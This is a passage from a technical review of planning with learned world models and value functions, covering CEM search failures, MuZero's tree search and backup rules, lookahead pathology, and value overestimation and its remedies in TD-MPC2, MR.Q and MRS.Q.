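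The researchers substituted other successful plans for the known solution to check whether the choice affected how each failure was labeled. The label stayed the same for all 20 failures on the PushT development tasks and for 49 of 50 on Metaworld. The Metaworld tasks were shorter than the official ones, which set goals 100 steps ahead. The planner plans only 6 planning steps (30 simulator steps) ahead, so no plan of that length could reach an official goal, and the test would have no successful plan to use for comparison.

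### What a larger search changes

The researchers then made the cross-entropy planner's search four times as large. For each task, they recorded how much this changed the predicted and real costs of the chosen plan. They had predicted beforehand that the correlation between the two changes would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

| Task and model | Successes, normal search | Successes, larger search | Correlation between cost changes |
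|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.51 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 | −0.02 |

All four correlations matched the prediction. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but these changes were almost unrelated to the changes in real cost.

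JEPA-WM fits the explanation less well. Its successes on Metaworld rose by 7, although the researchers had expected a net gain of at most 3. A difference this large could easily be chance ($p = 0.21$). Its two correlations are also too close together to show that the tasks differ, so the clear evidence comes from DINO-WM.

A larger run of the cross-entropy method also samples different regions, so the researchers separately varied only the number of plans to choose from. On PushT, choosing from all 900 executed plans solved 69% of the tasks, and only 73% had a working plan among the 900. On Metaworld, they used 30 recorded action sequences per task. At least one worked in 95% of tasks, but DINO-WM's choice solved only 50%, compared with 45% for a random choice. Having more sequences to choose from raised success from 47% to 63% where the model ranked them most accurately, but lowered it from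 42% to 32% where the model ranked them least accurately. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than tests of the predictions they fixed in advance.

### Changing only the model

PushT and Metaworld differ in much more than model accuracy. To isolate the effect of accuracy, the researchers stayed with PushT and quantized the model's predictor, storing its numbers at lower precision. They classified failures on 32 development tasks, then ran 96 new episodes in which the search began from recorded actions similar to the task.

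| Precision | DINO-WM: share of scoring failures | DINO-WM: successes | JEPA-WM: share of scoring failures | JEPA-WM: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

As the model got worse, scoring failures replaced search failures as the majority. This happened at 6 bits for DINO-WM and at 4 bits for JEPA-WM. Some percentages are based on very few cases, such as two of six failures for JEPA-WM at full precision.

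The best way to use the recorded actions depended on the model's precision. Executing the average of the 30 most similar recordings, without any model, solved 53 of the 96 episodes. Searching with the model did much better than this at full precision but much worse at 3 bits. Near the precision where the better method changed, the results were too close to reliably tell which was better.

The experiment shows that a change in the model alone can turn search failures into scoring failures, though rounding errors may not resemble the errors of a model trained on too little data. Moving the goal from 30 to 60 time steps away had a similar effect on DINO-WM. Scoring failures made up 3 of its 20 failures at 30 steps and 13 of 25 at 60. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures at 60 steps were still search failures.

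### When the search is the weak point

*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) eliminated prediction errors by replacing the learned predictions with rollouts in the real simulator. It kept the cross-entropy planner and its budget of 300 plans per round for 30 rounds. Success did not improve on Two-Room, a task of moving through a doorway (87.7% to 85.5%), but rose modestly on a cube-pushing task (66.2% to 76.8%).

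The planner chose a plan twice in each episode, and the researchers checked the set of candidate plans it considered each time. In 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes and 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes, neither set contained a plan that reached the goal. When a set did contain such plans, the cost function nearly always ranked one of them first. Starting the search from a recorded demonstration and adding a second network that judges whether actions suit the goal raised success to 99.2% in Two-Room and 94.7% in the cube task, even with the imperfect learned model.

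This is strong evidence that the search was the main obstacle on these two tasks, but it doesn't show how a larger search would have done. The planner still measured distance to the goal in the learned latent space, so a misleading distance could have steered the search away from good plans. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to this cost function and search budget.

Yin and colleagues estimated, without a perfect model, how much a better search could help. They reran the same tasks with a different planner but kept the models, costs and budgets the same. Any reduction in the failure rate must then come from the search.

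Their planner corrects a mismatch between sampling and training. DINO-WM predicts five actions ahead at a time, and neighbouring actions in its training data are usually similar. The standard planner draws all five independently, so they tend to cancel out. If each draw has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$, compared with 0.89 in the recorded data. The standard planner therefore seldom samples a sustained push in one direction. Their planner instead draws one action and holds it for all five steps.

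Over 1,188 episodes with three world models, this reduced failures from 135 to 61. A better search could therefore have avoided at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance at the 95% confidence level. Failures fell by 74% on two navigation tasks and by 34% on PushT. An even better planner might avoid some of the remaining 61.

Yin and colleagues call all of these search errors. Their term is broader than the search failures in *Search or Scoring?* because it includes cases in which a planner picks an overrated plan that another planner would have avoided. Their comparison measures how much changing the planner can help, but it doesn't show which kind of failure the change prevented.

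The study compared predicted and real costs on 24 PushT tasks. It also tested a second planner, NG, which executes the single best-scoring plan instead of the mean of the elites.

| Planner | Actions | Movements outside the training range | Median real cost | Median predicted cost | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Independent | 0% | 0.147 | 0.089 | 17 |
| Cross-entropy | Held for five steps | 0.7% | 0.081 | 0.075 | 21 |
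| NG | Independent | 5.6% | 0.278 | 0.123 | 11 |
| NG | Held for five steps | 35.4% | 0.535 | 0.132 | 6 |

With the cross-entropy method, holding actions improved the plans and nearly closed the gap between predicted and real cost. A better search therefore doesn't have to increase overestimation. The standard planner had already stayed within the training range, so avoiding unfamiliar movements can't explain the gain.

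With NG, the same change had the opposite effect. A single held action can push far in one direction, and over a third of the movements were outside the range of the training data. The model scored these plans well, but their real cost was four times the predicted cost. The two planners also search differently, so executing a single plan instead of a mean may not be the only cause of the difference. Over the full set of 96 PushT tasks, holding actions reduced NG's successes from 52 to 34 and raised the cross-entropy method's from 62 to 75.

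## Value estimates in tree search

The cross-entropy method and gradient search both score complete action sequences. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows a tree of possible actions and explores the promising branches more deeply. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, ran this search with the exact rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules with a learned model. The model predicts rewards, values and a policy from a hidden state, and its training does not require that state to match the real one.

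### One simulation, step by step

Each node of the tree stands for a state and each branch for an action. A branch stores the number of times the search has taken it, $N(s,a)$, the average return from those visits, $Q(s,a)$, and the probability that a learned policy gives the action, $P(s,a)$. This last number is the policy prior. One simulation in MuZero has four steps:

1. Selection: start at the current state and keep choosing the action with the highest value of the formula below, until the path reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried.
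2. Expansion: use the dynamics model to predict the reward and next state for that action, and add the new state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: predict the new state's value and its policy prior.
4. Backup: for every branch on the path, add up the discounted predicted rewards from there on and the discounted value of the new state, then include this return in the branch's average.

The selection formula is

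$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad c = 1.25 + \ln\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

The second term is an exploration bonus that is large for actions with high probability under the policy and shrinks as an action's visit count grows. The factor $c$ stays close to 1.25 until a node has thousands of visits.

Suppose the search has tried left 7 times and right 3 times. Left has an average return of 0.50 and a prior of 0.6, and right has an average return of 0.45 and a prior of 0.4. Left scores $0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80$ and right scores $0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85$, so the next simulation goes right. If that simulation ends in a new state with a predicted value of 0.65, and there are no rewards or discounting, the average return for right rises to $(3 \times 0.45 + 0.65)/4 = 0.50$.

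MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then samples a move with probabilities based on the visit counts at the root. A single overrated state deep in the tree therefore can't determine the move unless the search visits it many times.

### Averages, maximums and the power mean

A node's value should be that of its best action, but that action is unknown during the search. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) compares ways to estimate this value in Crazy Stone, an early Go program. The average over all simulations is too low because it includes simulations of poor moves. The maximum of the moves' estimated values is too high, for the same reason that Q-learning overestimates.

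In this example, a node has two actions, worth 10 and 6 points, and each simulation returns the action's true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 10. The errors below are for visit counts that don't depend on the simulation results.

| Visits to the better and worse action | Error of the average | Error of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| 950 and 50 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

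As the search grows, the error in the average shrinks because a larger share of visits goes to the better action, and the error in the maximum shrinks because the noise averages out.

The maximum does much worse in Go, where many moves are available. Coulom took 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's self-play games and compared each estimate with a reference value from twice as many simulations. The errors are in points on a 9×9 board.

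| Simulations | Average | Maximum | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 | +37.0 | −1.4 |
| 1,024 | −4.9 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| 8,192 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| 262,144 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The average had a smaller typical error than the maximum up to about 33,000 simulations, and the maximum had the smaller error from about 66,000. Coulom also hand-tuned a mix of the average and the value of a leading move. The reference values came from this mix, which probably makes its error look smaller than it is.

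Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the hand-tuned blend with a power mean, which has a single setting $p$:

$$V(s) = \Big(\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,Q(s,a)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the node, and the values of $Q$ must be positive. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. With 6 and 4 visits and the true values of 10 and 6, the result is 8.4 at $p = 1$, 9.0 at $p = 4$ and 9.7 at $p = 16$. With noisy estimates, a larger $p$ also gives more weight to estimates that are too high.

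Dam and colleagues proved that the search still converges to the correct value for any fixed $p$ of at least 1, but their bound on the remaining bias shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/p}$ after $n$ simulations, so the guarantee is weaker for larger $p$. The power mean beat the plain average in their tests, but it is still a compromise between two biases, and the best $p$ depends on the problem.

### How overrated branches attract visits

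MuZero can still overestimate values even though it backs up averages. Its selection formula sends more simulations to branches with high estimates, so those branches make up more of the average.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5 and have equal priors, but the model overrates every state that follows the first one by 0.2. Solving the selection formula for the visit counts gives approximately these results:

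| Simulations | Visits to the overrated action | Visits to the other action | Value at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 800 | 720 | 80 | 0.68 |

Equal visits would have given a value of 0.60. As the search grows, the value approaches the maximum of 0.70. When the error affects the whole branch, averaging delays the overestimation but does not prevent it.

An error in a single state's value is less harmful because further simulations dilute it. If the model values a new state at 0.9 instead of 0.5, but values everything below it correctly, nine more simulations through that state bring the average down to 0.54. An error in a predicted reward does not fade, because every simulation that passes through that step adds the same wrong reward. An excess of 0.4 remains 0.4 after any number of visits.

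The size of the effect also depends on which quantity the network estimates. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), errors in learned action values varied more than errors in learned state values, which gives the search larger overestimates to select. In MuZero, one large overestimate can also shrink the differences between other values, because MuZero rescales all values so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest 1. If ordinary values lie between 1 and 2 and the model wrongly predicts 11 somewhere, the ordinary values are rescaled to between 0 and 0.1. The search then chooses among them largely according to the prior.

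### When the model treats luck as a choice

MuZero's dynamics model is deterministic, so it predicts a single next state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for future work. When transitions are random, a deterministic model can let the planner choose outcomes that actually depend on chance.

Suppose a player can take a guaranteed 6 points or draw a card from a deck in which half the cards are winners. After seeing the card, the player can fold for 0 points or claim, which gains 10 points with a winner and loses 10 with a loser. A good player claims only with a winner, so drawing is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ points on average, which is less than the guaranteed 6.

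Suppose a deterministic model is trained on games by this good player. Training starts from the state before the draw, feeds in the recorded actions and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. Whenever the player drew and then claimed, the reward was 10, so the model learns that drawing and claiming earns 10, and that drawing and folding earns 0. Its hidden state after the draw can't contain the card, so it predicts a reward of 10 for claiming whatever the card is.

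More search makes the estimate worse. The first simulation that draws stops after the draw, where the value network has learned the correct average of 5. Later simulations try claiming and folding, and the selection formula sends most of them to claiming. The estimate for drawing therefore climbs towards 10, and the planner draws instead of taking the certain 6. Even if the recorded player had wrongly claimed with one loser in ten, the model would predict 8.2 for claiming.

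A search that represents chance separately avoids this error. It adds a chance node after the draw, averages over the possible cards, and chooses an action only once the card is known. Dam and colleagues make the same distinction in their backup rule. They apply the power mean only across actions and take an ordinary average of the values of randomly sampled next states. Taking a maximum across next states would assume that the player can choose the card.

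### What MuZero's model predicts well

Even in a deterministic world, MuZero's model is accurate only for some action sequences. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on a deterministic version of the game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for an action sequence with the total reward the sequence actually earned.

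For actions the agent itself would take, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested. These were 10 steps in the first two tasks and 5 in Breakout, the same numbers of steps over which MuZero had trained its model. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

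In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when predicting the rewards of the same agent's later, better policies. A planner using such a model may not identify a better policy even when its search finds one, which limits how much it can improve on the agent's current behaviour.

To test the effect on planning, He and colleagues ran the search with and without the policy prior. They replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts in the model to isolate the model's contribution. Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than search with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

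The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, search with the prior stayed closer to the learned policy than search without it, and the model made smaller errors on the trajectories the search explored. He et al. measured the absolute size of the errors, so their results don't show whether the model's predictions were too high or too low.

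The prior can also cause overestimation. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a network that is overconfident in unfamiliar positions may give almost no probability to an opponent's strongest reply. The search then rarely or never examines that reply, so the move that the reply refutes looks better than it is.

Under the selection formula, the search can overlook an opponent's winning reply for a long time. Suppose the opponent's favoured reply has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.5 for the opponent, while a winning reply has a prior of 0.001 and starts with a value of 0, as untried actions do in MuZero. The search would try the winning reply only after about 44,000 visits to that position, far more than the 800 simulations MuZero runs for a whole move.

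### Larger search budgets

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times as long as those in training, and it matched AlphaZero, which uses the game's exact rules. In Atari, where it had trained with 50 simulations per move, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. They suggest that MuZero's model was less accurate in Atari.

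Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested MuZero agents on seven tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and the puzzle game Sokoban. The agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move. Searching with this training budget improved scores by 7.4 percentage points over the policy alone. With 625 simulations per move, the typical score was 4.7 points lower than with the training budget.

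With more search, results improved slightly on Sokoban and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, but got worse on Minipacman, a small maze game. The ghosts in Minipacman move at random, so the deterministic model may have treated some of their moves as choices, although Hamrick and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

One experiment tested whether a perfect model would help by replacing the learned dynamics with the real simulator. More search then tended to raise scores in every task except the Atari game Hero, but the typical gain over the normal search budget was only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Some of that gain came from information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

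The value function was a more serious problem. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions without a policy prior, performance collapsed. It also collapsed when the search used the real simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part of the search. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy without search, probably because the value function is least accurate after actions the agent rarely takes, and a search without the prior gives those actions an equal chance of being chosen.

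Minipacman agents showed a similar pattern when moved to new mazes. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, scores were somewhat higher but began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Better dynamics thus allowed a larger search, but errors in the value function and prior still seemed to limit it. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that improving the search's own objective guarantees a better real result only if the values are exact.

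Too much search during training can also hurt the learned policy. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with different search budgets and then tested their policies without search. More simulations helped overall, but the largest budgets gave worse policies in many tasks.

### Measuring overestimation in a drafting game

A fall in score shows that a search has gone wrong, but not how much it overestimated. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) measured overestimation more directly, using an AlphaZero-style search on the draft in the video game Heroes of the Storm, where two teams each choose five heroes from a pool of 90 before the match. The rules of the draft are known, so the search needed only a learned estimate of each team's chance of winning and a model of the opponent's choices. It treated the opponent's turns as chance nodes.

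The researchers trained the value network on 1.87 million recorded drafts. Of the teams the search chose, 63% contained a trio of heroes that people had played together fewer than 25 times in the training data, compared with 5% of human teams. But on 260,539 later games between people, the network was no less accurate for rare teams than for common ones.

The overestimation they did find came from selection, which is the optimizer's curse without any distribution shift. For the tenth of human teams whose hero combinations it rated highest, the network's estimates were too high by about 1.45 percentage points, whether the teams were rare or common.

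To measure how much errors in the learned values hurt the search, Segan and colleagues built simulated versions of the game in which every team had a known true value. Replacing the learned values with the true ones raised the search's real win rate by 1.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6). When they retrained the value network on results from these simulated games, the search's predictions were not systematically too high.

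The errors may have been small because the search stayed close to the training data. Only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that never appeared in that data. The network became overconfident when the statistics it was given in training included the result of the game it was predicting. Search then raised the network's predicted win rate, but separately trained models rated the resulting drafts as worse.

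### When more search hurts despite perfect values

More search can lead to worse decisions even when nothing is overrated. Researchers discovered this effect in the 1980s in minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides, and named it lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proved that it can also occur in Monte Carlo tree search. Their theorem has the following conditions:

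- Two players take turns in an artificial game where every position is a win for one side or the other.
- Whenever a player has a winning position, exactly one move keeps the win and all others lose it. Nguyen and Ramanujan call this a critical rate of 1.
- The search backs up averages and uses an older selection rule called UCT, which has no policy prior and adds a bonus of $c\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$ to each action's value.
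- The exploration constant $c$ is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$, where $N$ is the total number of simulations.

The theorem holds even if the search has the true value of every position it reaches. The huge exploration constant makes the search spread its visits evenly, so it fills the tree level by level. The average then depends mostly on the deepest positions, where the winning and losing moves look almost alike.

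With two moves per position, we can calculate the share of positions that are wins for the first player:

| Levels below the first move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |

The gap halves with each level and is 0.1 percentage points after ten. By then, chance differences in which positions the search has reached can outweigh the gap, though it would have been clear in a smaller search.

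For 1,000 simulations, the required exploration constant is about 8,500, far above a common choice of 1.4. In experiments, however, Nguyen and Ramanujan found the effect at much lower values. They used imperfect position scores modelled on those of a chess engine and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, larger searches chose worse moves at every exploration constant tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and exploration was high, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

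They also estimated critical rates in real chess and found values above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of sampled positions. They did not show that more simulations make the search worse in real chess, where critical rates vary from position to position.

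## What happens when a value function learns from data gathered by search

Search also affects what a system learns, because the actions a planner executes become training data. In robot control, this causes a problem when the value function learns from the planner's actions but estimates the return of a separate policy network.

TD-MPC2 works this way. At each step, its planner compares 512 plans of three actions each, including 24 from the policy network, and refines them over several rounds in much the same way as the cross-entropy method. The system stores the action it executes, $a$, with the reward and the next state. The value function later trains on that record with the target

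$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The planner chose $a$, but $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy network would take next. If the planner never takes that action, the stored data cannot correct the action's estimated value. The policy network learns to pick actions with high estimated values, so it tends to pick overrated ones. The next search relies on the same estimates, because it adds $\gamma^3 Q(\hat z_3, \pi(\hat z_3))$ to the score of every plan.

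Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that using the planner to choose the next action in the value function's target would take too much computation, because each of the 256 examples in a training batch would need a separate search.

### An error that the planner never tests

*TD-M(PC)2* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small graph of states. In a similar example, a robot at a junction can take exit A, which earns 5, or exit B, which earns 3. Both end the episode. The value function estimates A correctly, but it has no data on B and estimates it at 8, so the policy network picks B. The planner looks one step ahead with an accurate model, predicts the correct rewards and picks A. The stored data fill up with examples of A, and the error about B remains.

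Without discounting, every action that leads to the junction now has a target of 8. Suppose the robot can go either to the junction or to a place worth 6. A one-step planner picks the junction and earns 5. If the policy network had been in control, it would have tried exit B, earned 3 and corrected the estimate. The planner correctly avoids exit B, so the error that led it to choose the junction over the better place remains.

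Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the error in a value estimate into two parts:

$$\hat V - V_{\text{planner}} = (\hat V - V_{\text{policy}}) + (V_{\text{policy}} - V_{\text{planner}})$$

At the junction, the value estimate is 8, the planner's return is 5, and the policy network's return is 3. The gap between the estimate and the planner's return is $8 - 5 = (8 - 3) + (3 - 5)$. The second term is negative whenever the planner outperforms the policy network, so it partly offsets the first. Overestimation therefore looks larger when researchers compare value estimates with the policy network's return than with the planner's.

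Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the policy network's return. The estimates were too high by 15% on a task with 4 action dimensions and by 231% on one with 36. On two tasks with a humanoid robot that has 61 action dimensions, they were too high by 746% and 2,159%. Much of the increase is probably because a space with more dimensions contains many more actions that the planner never tries.

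### Random search can fail with a perfect model

Chang and colleagues first show that search can fail for a reason unrelated to overestimation. In their example, a chain of states leads to a reward at the far end. One action moves the agent forward, and all others lead to a dead end worth nothing. The planner has a perfect model and a perfect value function, but samples its plans uniformly at random. With $A$ actions per state, a plan of $n$ steps scores above zero only if every step is the right one, which has probability $1/A^n$. The chance of finding at least one such plan among $m$ samples is

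$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m$$

With ten actions and 1,000 random plans, the chance that at least one plan reaches the reward is 63% when the reward is 3 steps away, 1% at 5 steps and one in ten million at 10. An agent that skipped the search and took the action with the highest value would reach the reward every time.

A planner that starts from a policy's suggestions would do much better. If the policy picked the right action 90% of the time, a ten-step plan sampled from it would have a 35% chance of working, and at least one of 24 such plans would almost certainly work. The example helps to explain why planners such as TD-MPC2's use a policy and a short horizon, but not why these planners fail.

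### The same planner in two systems

Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with a similar method, MR.Q, to find out when search helps in trained systems. MR.Q also trains a model of the environment, but only to help its networks learn useful features, and it acts with its policy network without searching. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, using the same 17 tasks for both. Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 tasks but raised TD-MPC2's on 12.

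Differences in model accuracy did not account for this. MR.Q predicted states over the three-step horizon more accurately than TD-MPC2 on 13 tasks, and predicted return more accurately on 11. On a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, MR.Q's predicted returns were off by 4.0 on average and TD-MPC2's by 41.2. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score on that task by 757 points out of a possible 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

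However, the researchers measured these errors along the paths that trained agents took, not on all the plans that the planner compared. In the maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model was accurate on recorded actions but very inaccurate on the plans that search found. The result therefore shows that accuracy on an agent's usual behaviour is a poor guide to whether search will help. A test on the planner's candidate plans might have been more informative.

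Overestimation corresponded more closely to whether search helped or hurt. Chang and colleagues measured it by comparing value estimates with the return of whatever chose the actions, which was the planner in the versions with search. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. Overestimation was lowest on Ant, a task that involves controlling a four-legged robot and the only one where search helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation was high on the five tasks where search hurt its performance.

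### Taking the lowest of ten value estimates

Chang and colleagues' corrected version of MR.Q, called MRS.Q, searches with the same planner but trains ten value functions. It uses the lowest of their estimates both in the training target and at the end of each plan:

$$r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \pi(s')) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{2}\gamma^k \hat r_k + \gamma^3 \min_i Q_i(\hat z_3, \pi(\hat z_3))$$

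MR.Q already took the lower of two estimates in its target, but taking the lowest of ten makes the correction much stronger. If the errors are independent and normal, the correction averages 1.54 standard deviations instead of 0.56. It is usually largest for unfamiliar actions, because the value functions' estimates differ most where there is little data. If the ten estimates for exit B ranged from 2 to 14, using the lowest would reduce the target for reaching the junction from 8 to at most 5, and the planner would choose the place worth 6.

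MRS.Q's smaller changes are that it adds no random noise to its actions, normalises its latent states as TD-MPC2 does, and puts more weight on predicting when an episode will end.

The researchers trained each method ten times for a million steps on three collections of simulated robot tasks. In the results below, a Gym score of 1 matches the score of TD3, an older method, and the other scores are average returns divided by 1,000.

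| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding search to MR.Q without MRS.Q's fix more than halved its score on Gym but improved its results on HumanoidBench with hands. MRS.Q recovered the whole loss on Gym. On the DeepMind Control Suite, it remained slightly below MR.Q without search.

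Chang and colleagues then changed one part of MRS.Q at a time. The table gives the resulting change in score.

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Five value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Twenty value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
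| Lowest of a random pair from the ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Average of the ten during search | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

The last Gym figure may understate the loss, because the scores for individual tasks imply a drop of 0.72. Either way, taking the minimum only during training was not enough on Gym or on HumanoidBench with hands. When TD-MPC2 used the minimum of ten value functions, its average score rose on all four benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.11, although the gain on Gym could be due to chance.

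The authors acknowledge that MRS.Q takes a lot of computing time and helps less on tasks with frequent rewards and no early end, such as those in the DeepMind Control Suite. It keeps TD-MPC2's short horizon, and they tested it only on continuous control. A million steps on one Gym task took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 hours with MR.Q and ten value functions, and 53 hours with MRS.Q, so most of the extra time went on search.

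The comparison doesn't include MR.Q with ten value functions and no search, so we can't tell how much of MRS.Q's advantage over MR.Q comes from search. On HumanoidBench, MRS.Q also chose a new action at every step, while MR.Q chose one every two steps.

### Training the policy to copy the planner

Another remedy is to make the policy network behave more like the planner, so that training targets use actions the data cover. Lin and colleagues' method, TD-M(PC)², does this by changing fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code. It still trains the policy network to choose actions with high estimated values, but also to favor actions that the planner was likely to take.

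This change more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on HumanoidBench with hands after two million steps, and it greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues measured it. The gain on the DeepMind Control Suite was small. On the two tasks they used to test variants, a policy that only imitated the planner did almost as well, which suggests that avoiding unfamiliar actions matters more than seeking high values.

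Lin and colleagues also argue that the mismatch builds up during training. They bound the difference in return between planner and policy after each round of training. The bound includes the previous round's difference multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}$$

where $H$ is the planner's horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 3$, this factor is about 66. The bound therefore allows very fast growth, but it can't show that such growth happens, because after a few rounds it exceeds the largest possible return. The authors themselves call it quite loose.

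Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced BOOM in *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model*. BOOM also combines value-seeking with imitation, but gives more weight to stored actions with high estimated values. They state that if the planner's and policy's action distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, their returns differ by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$.

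For ordinary discounted returns, this bound appears to lack a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the planner earns 1 at every step, and the policy copies it except that at each step it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling, which ends all reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound limits the difference in return to 4.5, but the policy loses about 9. A second theorem limits how far the value estimates for the planner's and policy's actions can differ. It doesn't limit the error in either estimate, so both could be equally inflated.

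*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces BMPC, which trains its policy network only to imitate the planner, not to seek high values. The system regularly replans from a few stored states to keep the planner's examples up to date. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the policy network performed nearly as well as the planner. On the seven hardest tasks, BMPC needed about a quarter as many steps as TD-MPC2 to reach a good score.

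Better value estimates seem to explain BMPC's advantage over TD-MPC2. When Wang and colleagues used the imitating policy only to propose plans for TD-MPC2's planner, performance on two difficult tasks did not improve, but it did when they used the policy in the value function's training targets.

### How the remedies compare

Chang and colleagues object that copying makes the policy network follow a moving target. Over intervals of 1,000 training steps, they found, the planner's choices changed much more than the policy network's. They also ran the three copying methods on their own benchmarks:

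| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

BMPC did best on the DeepMind Control Suite, and MRS.Q did best on the other three benchmarks. Much of MRS.Q's lead on Gym comes from MR.Q, which scored 1.46 there without any search.

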